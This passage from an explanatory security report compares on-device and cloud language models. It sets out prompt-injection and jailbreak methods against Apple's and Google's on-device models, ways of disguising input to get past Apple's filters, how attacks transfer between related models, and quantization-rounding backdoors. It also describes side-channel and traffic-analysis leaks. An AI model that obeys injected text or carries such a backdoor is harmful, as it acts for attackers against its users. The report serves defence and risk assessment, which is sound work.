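where *g* is the gradient at that position. If *g* is (2, −1), *a* is (1, 0) and *b* is (0, 1), the estimate is −3, so the swap looks promising.

If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker improving a 20-token passage has about 640,000 single-token swaps to choose from. An attacker with the weights can estimate the effect of every swap with one gradient calculation, then test a few hundred of the most promising. An attacker with only black-box access would need about 114 days to try every swap in a single round, at the 5,600 answers a day calculated earlier for a warm device. Attackers without the weights therefore have a second language model write plausible injections, read the target's replies and revise the wording.

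*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared gradient-guided and black-box searches for attacks on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as e-mail. The study used 80 pairings of an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal, set in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and team chat. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the attacker's action, for example by sending an e-mail. Against Qwen3-4B, an open model about the size of the larger Gemini Nano, the gradient-guided search succeeded 24.1 per cent of the time and the black-box search 45.2 per cent.

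The researchers attribute the result to the gradient method's instability under limited computing time. Gradient estimates are reliable only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change. The result also compares two methods rather than two kinds of access. Someone who has the weights can also run the black-box search, so white-box access can only add to an attacker's options. The black-box search also used a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to write the injections.

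An attacker who takes a model from a phone may first have to convert it into a form that allows gradient calculations. REOM, the tool mentioned earlier, can do this, as can TIM, a similar tool that Huang and colleagues describe.

### What private rehearsal adds

Suppose an injection works once in 20 attempts, close to the rate that Hofer and colleagues found for the black-box search against GPT-5. An attacker who practises on a cloud service leaves about 19 failures in the provider's logs for every success, and the provider may block the account or the wording before the attack begins. An attacker who practises on a victim has to send that person about 20 strange e-mails. With an on-device model, the attacker can make the failed attempts on their own phone, where the vendor is unlikely to see them, and send the victim only the wording that worked.

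Rehearsing an attack also helps attackers who have the model's weights. They can search for hostile text on rented servers, but that text still has to get past the vendor's filters, which are separate from the model. A phone or laptop of the same kind as the target's lets them test the text against both the model and the filters.

An attack that works in the attacker's own tests may fail on the victim's phone, which may have another version of the model or an app with different instructions. These differences may offer less protection than they seem to. The attacker can often install the victim's app too, and Hofer and colleagues found that injections prepared against a range of tasks at once did as well as or better than injections tailored to a single task.

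Defenders can also test on-device models freely. Security companies have tested Apple's on-device model on their own machines. A cloud provider might have mistaken the same tests for an attack and closed their accounts.

### The RSAC attack on Apple's model

The best-documented attack on a phone maker's language model comes from RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference. Its researchers considered an app that uses Apple's on-device model to process e-mails, web pages or PDF documents. The attacker writes part of one such document but does not control the phone, the app or the app's instructions to the model. To succeed, the attacker must make the model drop its task and do something else without being stopped by Apple's input and output filters.

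The researchers combined a way of disguising harmful words from the filters with a reusable passage, found by automated search, that makes a model obey the instruction placed with it. To test the combination, they made three collections: instructions an app might give the model, offensive or harmful sentences for it to produce, and innocent Wikipedia paragraphs to surround the attack. For each test, they drew one item at random from each collection, assembled the prompt and sent it to the model through the operating system. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests, so the true success rate for prompts assembled this way is probably between about 67 and 83 per cent.

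The test measured whether the model would return text the attacker chose, and did not involve stealing anything from a real app. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket* warns that an attacker might reach health data or family videos, but this depends on what an app's developer allows the model to read and do. After a prompt injection, a summariser that can only display text might show the user a false warning or a fraudulent link. If the app also lets the model send messages, the attacker may be able to send messages too.

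RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than a million people were already using apps open to the attack. The estimate is rough because the researchers based it on the number of reviews for apps that Apple had highlighted as using the model, and assumed that between 0.5 and 5 per cent of customers write a review. That range alone makes the upper figure ten times the lower. Apps that Apple had not highlighted would add to the total. RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used the attack against real users.

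RSAC does not say which model it used to prepare the reusable passage. It believed that users could not read the weights of Apple's model directly, so it may have used a different model and expected the passage to work on Apple's too. If so, the study is also evidence that an attack prepared on one model can work on another. But Apple's adapter toolkit had given developers files for the version 26 base model, so RSAC could also have prepared the passage with white-box access to a very close copy. The difference matters to defenders because keeping the weights secret would not have stopped an attack prepared on another model.

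### CyCraft's more favourable results

A few months earlier, *A First Look*, by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, had reached a more reassuring conclusion. CyCraft tested Apple's model on a MacBook Pro on 21 June 2025, soon after Apple opened it to outside developers. The model scored 99.5 per cent on 2,280 jailbreak prompts, the best result among the small models compared. Another language model graded each answer on whether it was a refusal and on how convincing and specific it was. The test gave full marks if Apple's filter blocked the exchange.

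Apple's model did less well against injection. It resisted 70.4 per cent of 196 attempts, so about 58 succeeded. GPT-4.1-nano, a small cloud model from OpenAI, resisted 69.5 per cent, a negligible difference in a test of this size. The researchers also made 300 attempts to extract an app's system prompt. Apple's model scored 75.9 per cent and GPT-4.1-nano scored 51.7. The score depends on how much of the prompt's wording appeared in the answer, so Apple's result does not mean that its model kept the prompt entirely secret in three-quarters of the attempts.

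| | CyCraft | RSAC |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | First beta of macOS 26 | A version before 26.4 |
| Source of the hostile text | The user's own prompt | A document the app processes |
| Preparation | Mostly fixed prompts from public research | A passage found by search, plus a disguise for the filters |
| Result for injection | About 30 per cent of 196 attempts succeeded | 76 per cent of 100 attempts succeeded |

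The main difference is probably in the preparation. Apple could train its model and filters on attacks like those in public collections, while the RSAC researchers built theirs to defeat the filters. CyCraft's own work supports this explanation. Its researchers started from 50 harmful requests and had a second model revise each one in response to the replies from Apple's model. Of these runs, 13 ended with technical detail that an attacker might use. The researchers judged the runs by hand, so the 26 per cent is not directly comparable with the 0.5 points the model lost on fixed prompts, but the gap is large enough to matter. A developer who tests an app only with a published list of attacks will probably overestimate its safety.

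A high score can also come from blocking too much. A filter that rejected everything would score 100 per cent on CyCraft's jailbreak test, which included no harmless requests. Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a list of changes for developers, reports that Apple revised the filters in February 2026 to block harmless content less often.

CyCraft found that writing key words of an app's safety rules in capitals, as Apple recommends, raised the share of injection attempts blocked from 70.4 to 76.0 per cent, or about 11 more out of 196. This change takes little effort, but nearly a quarter of the attempts still succeeded. Restricting what the model can do after it reads a stranger's text should help more. For instance, an app might ask the user before it sends a message.

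Both companies tested models that Apple has since replaced, so neither the 99.5 nor the 76 per cent figure applies to AFM 3. Apple updated the on-device model with version 26.4 and again with version 27, and describes the latest one as rebuilt from the ground up.

### How long a repair takes to reach users

RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025. Apple released protections 160 days later, on 24 March 2026, with iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The evidence for the repair comes mainly from RSAC, although Apple reviewed RSAC's technical account before publication. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* also attributes the news of the repair to RSAC. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) lists dozens of fixes without crediting RSAC or mentioning Apple Intelligence. Apple could still have addressed the weakness, since it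 changed both the model and the filters in that release and may not have treated the attack as an ordinary software flaw. RSAC does not report repeating its 100 tests on the new version, so the drop in the success rate is unknown.

Running the model on a device does not explain all of the 160 days. Apple had to study the attack, change the model or filters, and check that the change did not break other features, as a cloud provider would. But a cloud provider can protect every user at once by putting a new filter on its servers, or add a temporary block while it works on a better repair. Apple had to release an update and wait for people to install it.

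The effect of that wait depends on how quickly people update. Suppose that 5 per cent never do and that half of the remaining users install the update in every 30-day period. The share still exposed *t* days after release is then

0.05 + 0.95 × (1/2)^(*t*/30).

After 90 days, about 17 per cent of users, or 170,000 in a million, still have not updated. Those who do update wait 43 days on average, so they are exposed for an average of about 203 days after the report. If the cloud provider also needed 160 days to prepare its repair, all of its users would be safe at that point. The 5 per cent and the 30 days are assumptions, and a vendor assessing its own risk should use its records of which versions its customers run.

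Apple sometimes has to issue security fixes for people who stayed on an older system. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) records that on 1 April 2026 the company offered that update to more devices to protect them from a set of web attacks called DarkSword. Apple had first shipped the fixes in 2025. DarkSword is unrelated to language models, but the same users would also have missed any model fix that came only with a newer system.

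Once researchers publish an attack, people who have not updated are at greater risk because attackers can copy the method. An attacker can also keep both an updated phone and an old one, and test which attacks still work on each. This is impossible with a cloud-hosted model once the provider has withdrawn the old version.

Google can update Gemini Nano without a new version of Chrome or Android, which should shorten the wait for a fix on connected devices. App developers can act before the vendor does by removing suspicious formatting from incoming text or switching off a feature that acts on that text. RSAC thought users could do little before the update except avoid apps that combined Apple's model with sensitive data.

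### Whether an attack carries over to a cloud relative

The ability to practise attacks for free on a phone would also threaten cloud-hosted models if those attacks worked on a related model in a data centre. Apple says that all its AFM 3 models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised. An attacker could try thousands of injections on a Mac, then send the most promising ones to the cloud model in a few hundred requests, which is within the daily allowance developers have reported.

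Experiments with open models show that related models often share weaknesses. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) prepared jailbreaks on eight public models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then tried them on versions fine-tuned for other work, such as mathematics or programming, without sending the target any practice queries. They looked for patterns in the public model's internal values that distinguish jailbreaks likely to survive fine-tuning. The average success rate was between 62.6 and 89.0 per cent, depending on the base model. An ordinary gradient search on the same public models had a success rate of only 9.4 to 39.6 per cent, so the danger depends heavily on the attacker's method.

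Fine-tuning and quantizing models for phones did not remove the weakness. Attacks succeeded 66 to 85 per cent of the time on models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters and 57 to 82 per cent of the time on models quantized to 4 bits. These results are a warning for any app developer who fine-tunes Gemma 4, because attackers can develop their attacks on the public version without taking anything from a phone.

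Attacks developed on open models transfer less consistently to large cloud models. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained an attack on Google's open Gemma 3 27B, and the attack jailbroke Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.23 per cent of the time. In *JailBound* (2026), jailbreaks prepared on an open Qwen model succeeded much less often on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Study | Prepared on | Tested on | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
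| Tan and colleagues | Gemma 7B | Five fine-tuned versions of it | 67.2% |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.76% |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.23% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |

The two studies used different methods, so their results don't establish that practising on a related model makes the attack twice as effective. The attack in *Not All Turns Matter* runs over several turns of conversation, and it reached 77.78 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro after training against a mixture of models. Practising on several models may therefore help as much as finding a related one. *JailBound* found much weaker transfer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and suggests that filtering on the provider's servers may be one reason. An attacker who practises on a phone cannot test the attack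 against that filtering.

All of these figures concern jailbreaks. Prompt injection is the greater danger to a phone's user. Hofer and colleagues found that injection attacks prepared on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. But GPT-5 is not related to those models, so the result does not settle whether attacks would transfer from Apple's or Google's on-device models to the same company's cloud models.

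No one appears to have published a test of whether attacks prepared on AFM 3 Core work on AFM 3 Cloud, or whether attacks on Gemini Nano 4 work on Google's cloud models. Attacks may or may not transfer between Apple's two models because, unlike a base model and its fine-tuned version, they have different architectures, and Apple does not explain how much of the shared foundation each retains. A cautious assessor should assume some transfer and test for it, which any developer with access to both models could do.

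Tan and colleagues propose a defence for companies that fine-tune a public model. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly reorders and rescales the weights without changing any of the model's answers. In their tests, this cut the success rate of attacks from between 67 and 89 per cent to between 18 and 31 per cent. The size of the effect is surprising, because a prompt that fools the public model must also fool the rearranged copy until fine-tuning changes it. Other researchers should try to reproduce the result. The defence depends on keeping the arrangement secret. Tan and colleagues concede that an attacker who could read the protected weights might work it out, and this is a real possibility on a phone.

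### When owners change their own copy

A phone's owner who gets past its protections may be able to change the model's weights, adapter or filter instead of searching for a prompt that the model won't refuse. They could fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, or skip the filter. Because the owner chose the change, any harm falls mainly on other people. As with stolen weights, the extra harm is probably modest when a free model could be altered in the same way.

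The app's developer is at risk if the business relies on the model's verdict. Suppose an expenses app has the on-device model check photographed receipts and sends only "approved" or "rejected" to the employer. An employee who alters the model, or just the message the app sends, can get any receipt approved. The developer should treat the verdict as a claim by the user and repeat important checks on a server, where the user cannot change the model.

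### When someone else changes the model

Malware could alter the model on a victim's phone so that it leaves fraud warnings out of summaries, or behaves normally until a message contains a certain phrase. This hidden behaviour is called a *backdoor*. Huang and colleagues describe several ways to add one to a model from a mobile app. DeepPayload adds a small branch to the computation that changes the answer when it detects a trigger. TYPHON rewrites selected weights without training and leaves the model's ordinary performance intact. The attacker has to find the few weights that matter, which would presumably be harder among the billions in a language model. The survey's examples largely concern image models.

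Malware would have to defeat a phone's operating system protections before it could alter the model that comes with the phone. At that point it could usually read the user's messages or change what appears on the screen, so the model is rarely the easiest target. Tampering might still appeal to an attacker who wants a lasting change that is hard to notice. Laptops may be more exposed. Chrome users can find and delete the Gemini Nano file, so a malicious program with the same permissions might be able to replace it unless Chrome verifies the file before loading it.

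Attackers can avoid the phone's protections by altering a model before the user installs it. They might distribute a modified copy of an app, or publish a model with a backdoor and wait for a developer to adopt it. Quantization makes such a backdoor harder to detect. With the scale factor of 0.05 used earlier, weights of 0.324 and 0.326 differ by only 0.002, but the first rounds to 0.30 and the second to 0.35. An attacker can place many weights just to one side or the other of these rounding boundaries, so that the model behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor, built by Ma and colleagues, that exploits rounding errors at 8 bits. A developer should therefore test the compressed file that customers will receive, even if the original has passed every test.

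Adapters create a similar risk. For its version 26 systems, Apple advised developers to keep adapters on a server, from which each customer's app would download the right one. An attacker who took over that server could try to send every customer a harmful adapter without changing the base model on their phones. Apple's decision to drop custom adapters closes this route on version 27. Developers who still distribute adapters, on Apple's older systems or with an open model, can sign each file with a key kept off the download server and have the app reject any file without a valid signature.

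Filters also need protection from tampering. If malware disables the filter on someone's phone, an injection that the filter would have blocked may get through, and the user may see no sign of the change. A cloud provider keeps its filter out of reach of malware on customers' phones, but an intruder who altered the provider's copy could expose every customer at once.

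## Comparing the exposure of the user's data

The logs that help a cloud provider detect model distillation also contain its customers' private text. An on-device model can answer without sending the user's text anywhere, which usually makes it safer for the user. It offers little extra protection if the device has malware, and none for requests that an app sends to a server without telling the user.

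### One message, two routes

Suppose a man texts his sister that he has epilepsy, and she asks her phone to draft a reply. With an on-device model, the message and the draft stay on her phone. An ordinary cloud service processes both in readable form on its server and may keep them in a log or her chat history.

The table lists who could read the text on each route. The last column assumes that Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's server system, works as Apple promises.

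| Possible reader | On-device model | Ordinary cloud service | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | Receive no copy | Those with access to logs or stored chats | None |
| Courts | Can demand the device | Can demand the device and the provider's records | Can demand the device; Apple has no stored text |
| Network observer | Sees no request | Sees the size and timing of encrypted data | Sees the size and timing of encrypted data |
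| Other apps | Blocked by the operating system, unless a side channel leaks the text | Blocked by the operating system | Blocked by the operating system |
| Malware that controls the device | Can read it | Can read it | Can read it |
| Thief with the unlocked device | Can read the messages and saved drafts | Can read these and the chat history | Can read the messages and saved drafts |

On-device and cloud-hosted models differ most in what data courts and the provider's staff can obtain. A court order can override a provider's promise to delete chats. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by news publishers. The users were not parties to the case. A court that wants text from a phone normally has to seek access to that phone, and its owner is more likely to know about it.

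Malware and thieves gain about as much on either route, because the phone displays the message and the draft in both cases.

Running a model on the device does not restrict what an app does with the user's text. AICore has no direct internet access, but the app that calls it may, and that app could upload the text. If an app has permission to send messages, a prompt injection might also make it send private text to a stranger.

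### Leaks from a local model to other programs

A model running locally shares the device's processors with other programs, which can sometimes detect traces of its computation. Using a cloud-hosted model avoids this risk.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that some graphics processors did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so another program could read what a language model had left there. An account of the same title by Trail of Bits (2024), the security company where they worked, describes a test on a desktop AMD graphics card running an open model with 7 billion parameters, in which each query leaked about 181 MB. The attacker could recognise the model from its leaked weights and download a public copy. They then found each token by multiplying the leaked hidden state, about 4 KB, by the public copy's last layer.

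The researchers reported no accuracy figure, but they said the stolen text was more than enough to uncover the answer, despite some missing, repeated and wrong words. They had replaced part of the model's software with their own version, which made the demonstration simpler. On iPhones, iPads and Android devices, they showed only that two cooperating programs could secretly pass data through the memory, according to SecurityWeek.

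The flaw affected some processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. By January 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still appeared vulnerable. Qualcomm and Imagination had issued fixes, while AMD was still considering its options.

Later attacks have used the processor's cache, a small memory for recently used data. To turn tokens back into text, the tokenizer looks each one up in a table, and lookups for different tokens use different parts of the cache. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, wait for the lookup, and measure how long its data takes to read back. Slow reads show which parts the lookup used.

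Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, used this method on an Intel laptop and an Intel desktop. They could observe only 64 parts of the cache, and a single measurement identified the right token less than 1 per cent of the time. They therefore sorted the tokens into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn a sequence of groups back into text. One of the models they attacked, Phi-3-mini, has about 32,000 tokens, so an average group contains 500. With groups of equal size, knowing the group provides

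log₂ 64 = 6

of the roughly 15 bits needed to identify a token. Grammar and context have to supply the rest.

A second language model judged that between 57 and 93 per cent of the complete reconstructed text answers meant the same as the originals. The judge was lenient, accepting one reconstruction in which a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome had become one about cyanobacteria and fungi. An eavesdropper would have learned the symptoms but not the illnesses. The attack did worse on a live installation of OpenClaw, a popular local agent, where the judge accepted 30 per cent of the answers' opening passages, compared with 62 per cent in the matching laboratory test.

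The spying program needs no special permissions, but it must first send the model its own prompts to learn which traces match which tokens. On the laptop, 250 prompts over about six minutes were enough. The program must also run on the same processor core as the model's software, which requires a feature Intel calls Hyper-Threading. Apple's processors and most phone processors lack this feature, and Weiss and colleagues did not test phones.

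A laptop owner can turn the feature off, though this may reduce the processor's performance by 25 to 35 per cent. Developers can restart the model's software often or rearrange the table while the software runs, but the attacker can then learn the traces again. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an earlier attack that could recover the prompt as well as the answer by monitoring a different table. That attack works only if the main processor handles that table and the two programs share the model's data in memory.

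On many laptops, a program running under the user's account can open the user's documents, so an attacker has little need for a cache attack. These attacks matter more where the operating system isolates programs from one another.

An attacker close to the device may be able to learn what a model is writing without installing a program. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer on a bare circuit board, and recorded its electromagnetic emissions. They identified which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model was writing with 97.2 per cent accuracy. But they had recorded each word more than 2,400 times, fixed the processor's speed, and arranged for the word always to come second in the answer. It would be much harder to read an unknown conversation from a phone, whose circuits are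 enclosed.

### Topics revealed by encrypted traffic

Encryption hides what a cloud model writes but not how much it writes at a time. With the usual methods,

encrypted size = original size + *C*,

where *C* is a small constant. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, so an observer sees a sequence of sizes and pauses. If *C* is 100 bytes, tokens of 3, 1 and 7 letters appear as 103, 101 and 107 bytes. Carlini and Nasr had already shown in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) that the timing alone could reveal a conversation's topic.

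Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested in *Whisper Leak* (2025) whether an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could use encrypted traffic to identify questions about one sensitive topic. They sent 28 cloud models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on wordings not used in training.

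The researchers scored the classifiers on precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged). They combined the two into one score, where 100 per cent means perfect precision and recall. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models and 71 per cent for the most resistant model.

A real observer would see such questions much less often, so the researchers estimated the results if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of these conversations with no false alarms.

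The test was too small to support that projection. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, there would be about 256 false alarms in a million unrelated conversations, compared with 5 to 20 correct finds. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading. Still, a government that wanted a list of people to investigate further might accept many false alarms.

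Providers can add random padding to each message, send several tokens together, or mix in fake messages. For GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect, each measure lowered the attack's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Sending at least five tokens at a time worked better for most of the other models tested. Fake messages doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or did not reply. The published scores all predate these fixes. McDonald and Bar Or thought that padding probably removed the practical risk from current attack methods.

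Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted encrypted conversations into six broad types, such as mathematics or programming, with 76.7 per cent accuracy. Random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. They ran open models on their own server, so they did not test the commercial fixes.

The network attack usually reveals less than the cache attack, but it needs no software on the victim's device and can cover everyone on a network. A network observer cannot measure anything about a message that stays on the phone.

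### Private Cloud Compute

PCC is a compromise for tasks too large for a phone. When Apple introduced it in 2024, it promised to use data only to answer the request, not to store it, and to keep it inaccessible even to Apple, as Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* (2026) recalls. An ordinary provider may make similar promises, but its customers have to take its word for them. Apple gives the user's device a way to check which software a server runs:

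1. Apple publishes each release of the server software and records its hash in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite.
2. The server's hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. This is attestation, as used earlier to check apps.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the same software in the log.
4. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it.

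Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of flaws, so outsiders still need to examine it.

Apple also requires that nobody can steer a particular person's requests to a server they have compromised. Suppose an attacker controls *k* of *n* servers and each request goes to one server at random. The chance that at least one of a user's *m* requests reaches the attacker is

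1 − (1 − *k*/*n*)^*m*.

If one server in 10,000 is compromised, a user who sends 1,000 requests has about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one reach it. The attacker would see a few requests from many people but could not choose whose.

### The move to Google Cloud

Until June 2026, PCC ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* then announced that the most demanding work would run in Google Cloud, using NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors with a TEE called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. PCC also still runs on Apple's servers, according to InfoQ (2026).

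Users of the new servers therefore depend on hardware from three more companies, in buildings where Google controls physical access. This matters because, as described earlier, researchers have defeated Intel's server TEEs with cheap circuit boards. Apple says it does not rely on TEEs alone. It keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data, the attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a failure in one vendor's hardware should not be enough to fake the attestation. Apple also controls the software, and its devices reject any version it has not approved.

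These measures sound strong, but the description of them comes from Apple. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this kind of protection, reports that researchers have not yet systematically studied how language models inside TEEs leak data through side channels.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for examining the version that runs on Apple's chips. They let anyone with a suitable Mac download the published software, check the log, run a release in a virtual machine, and modify it to look for flaws. Apple pays rewards for serious flaws.

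In June, Apple promised to publish all the software for the Google Cloud version, provide research tools and give researchers access to live servers. It said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. In July, InfoQ still listed the updated security guide and research programme as planned for later in the year. An assessor should check that Apple has delivered them before treating the two versions as equally well tested.

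Google announced a counterpart to Apple's system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's chips in a sealed part of Google's cloud, and the user's device checks the servers by attestation before sending data. Google says nobody but the user can read the data, not even Google. Google makes the chips, runs the data centres and writes the software, much as Apple did in its original design. The main outside check at launch was a review by the security company NCC Group, whereas Apple lets any researcher test its server software.

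### When a request leaves the device

Many products use both kinds of model, and the user may not know which one processed a request. In an app built with Google's tool for hybrid apps, the same button could process a message locally on a new phone but upload it from an old one that has no local model. In Chrome, requests that were processed locally could go to the cloud after the browser deletes its model.

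Even rare exceptions add up. If an app sends 5 per cent of requests to a server and each request is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 private messages leaves the device is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 per cent.

*Apple adds new popup for AI features* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple added a popup in July 2026 for features that send data to Google Cloud. The popup asks for the user's consent first and covers both iOS 26 and iOS 27 (MacDailyNews, *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud*, 2026). But users who agree to a feature do not learn from this which later requests leave the phone. A developer on Apple's forum asked how anyone could verify where Private Cloud Compute (PCC) had processed a given request, and whether an app could keep its data in one region (*Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*). Apple's June announcement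 does not answer either question, though a hospital or law firm may need both answers before it can use the service.

An app that uses both on-device and cloud models should choose where to process text based on how sensitive the text is, as well as which model is available. If the developer promises to process medical messages locally and the local model is missing, the app should refuse the task or ask the user before sending that message to the cloud. It should follow the same rule on every device and show whether it processed the text locally or in the cloud.

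An assessor can partly check whether a feature runs locally by switching off the network. If the feature stops working, it probably needs a server. If it still works, it can run locally but may use a server when one is available, so the assessor should also record the device's traffic with the network on.
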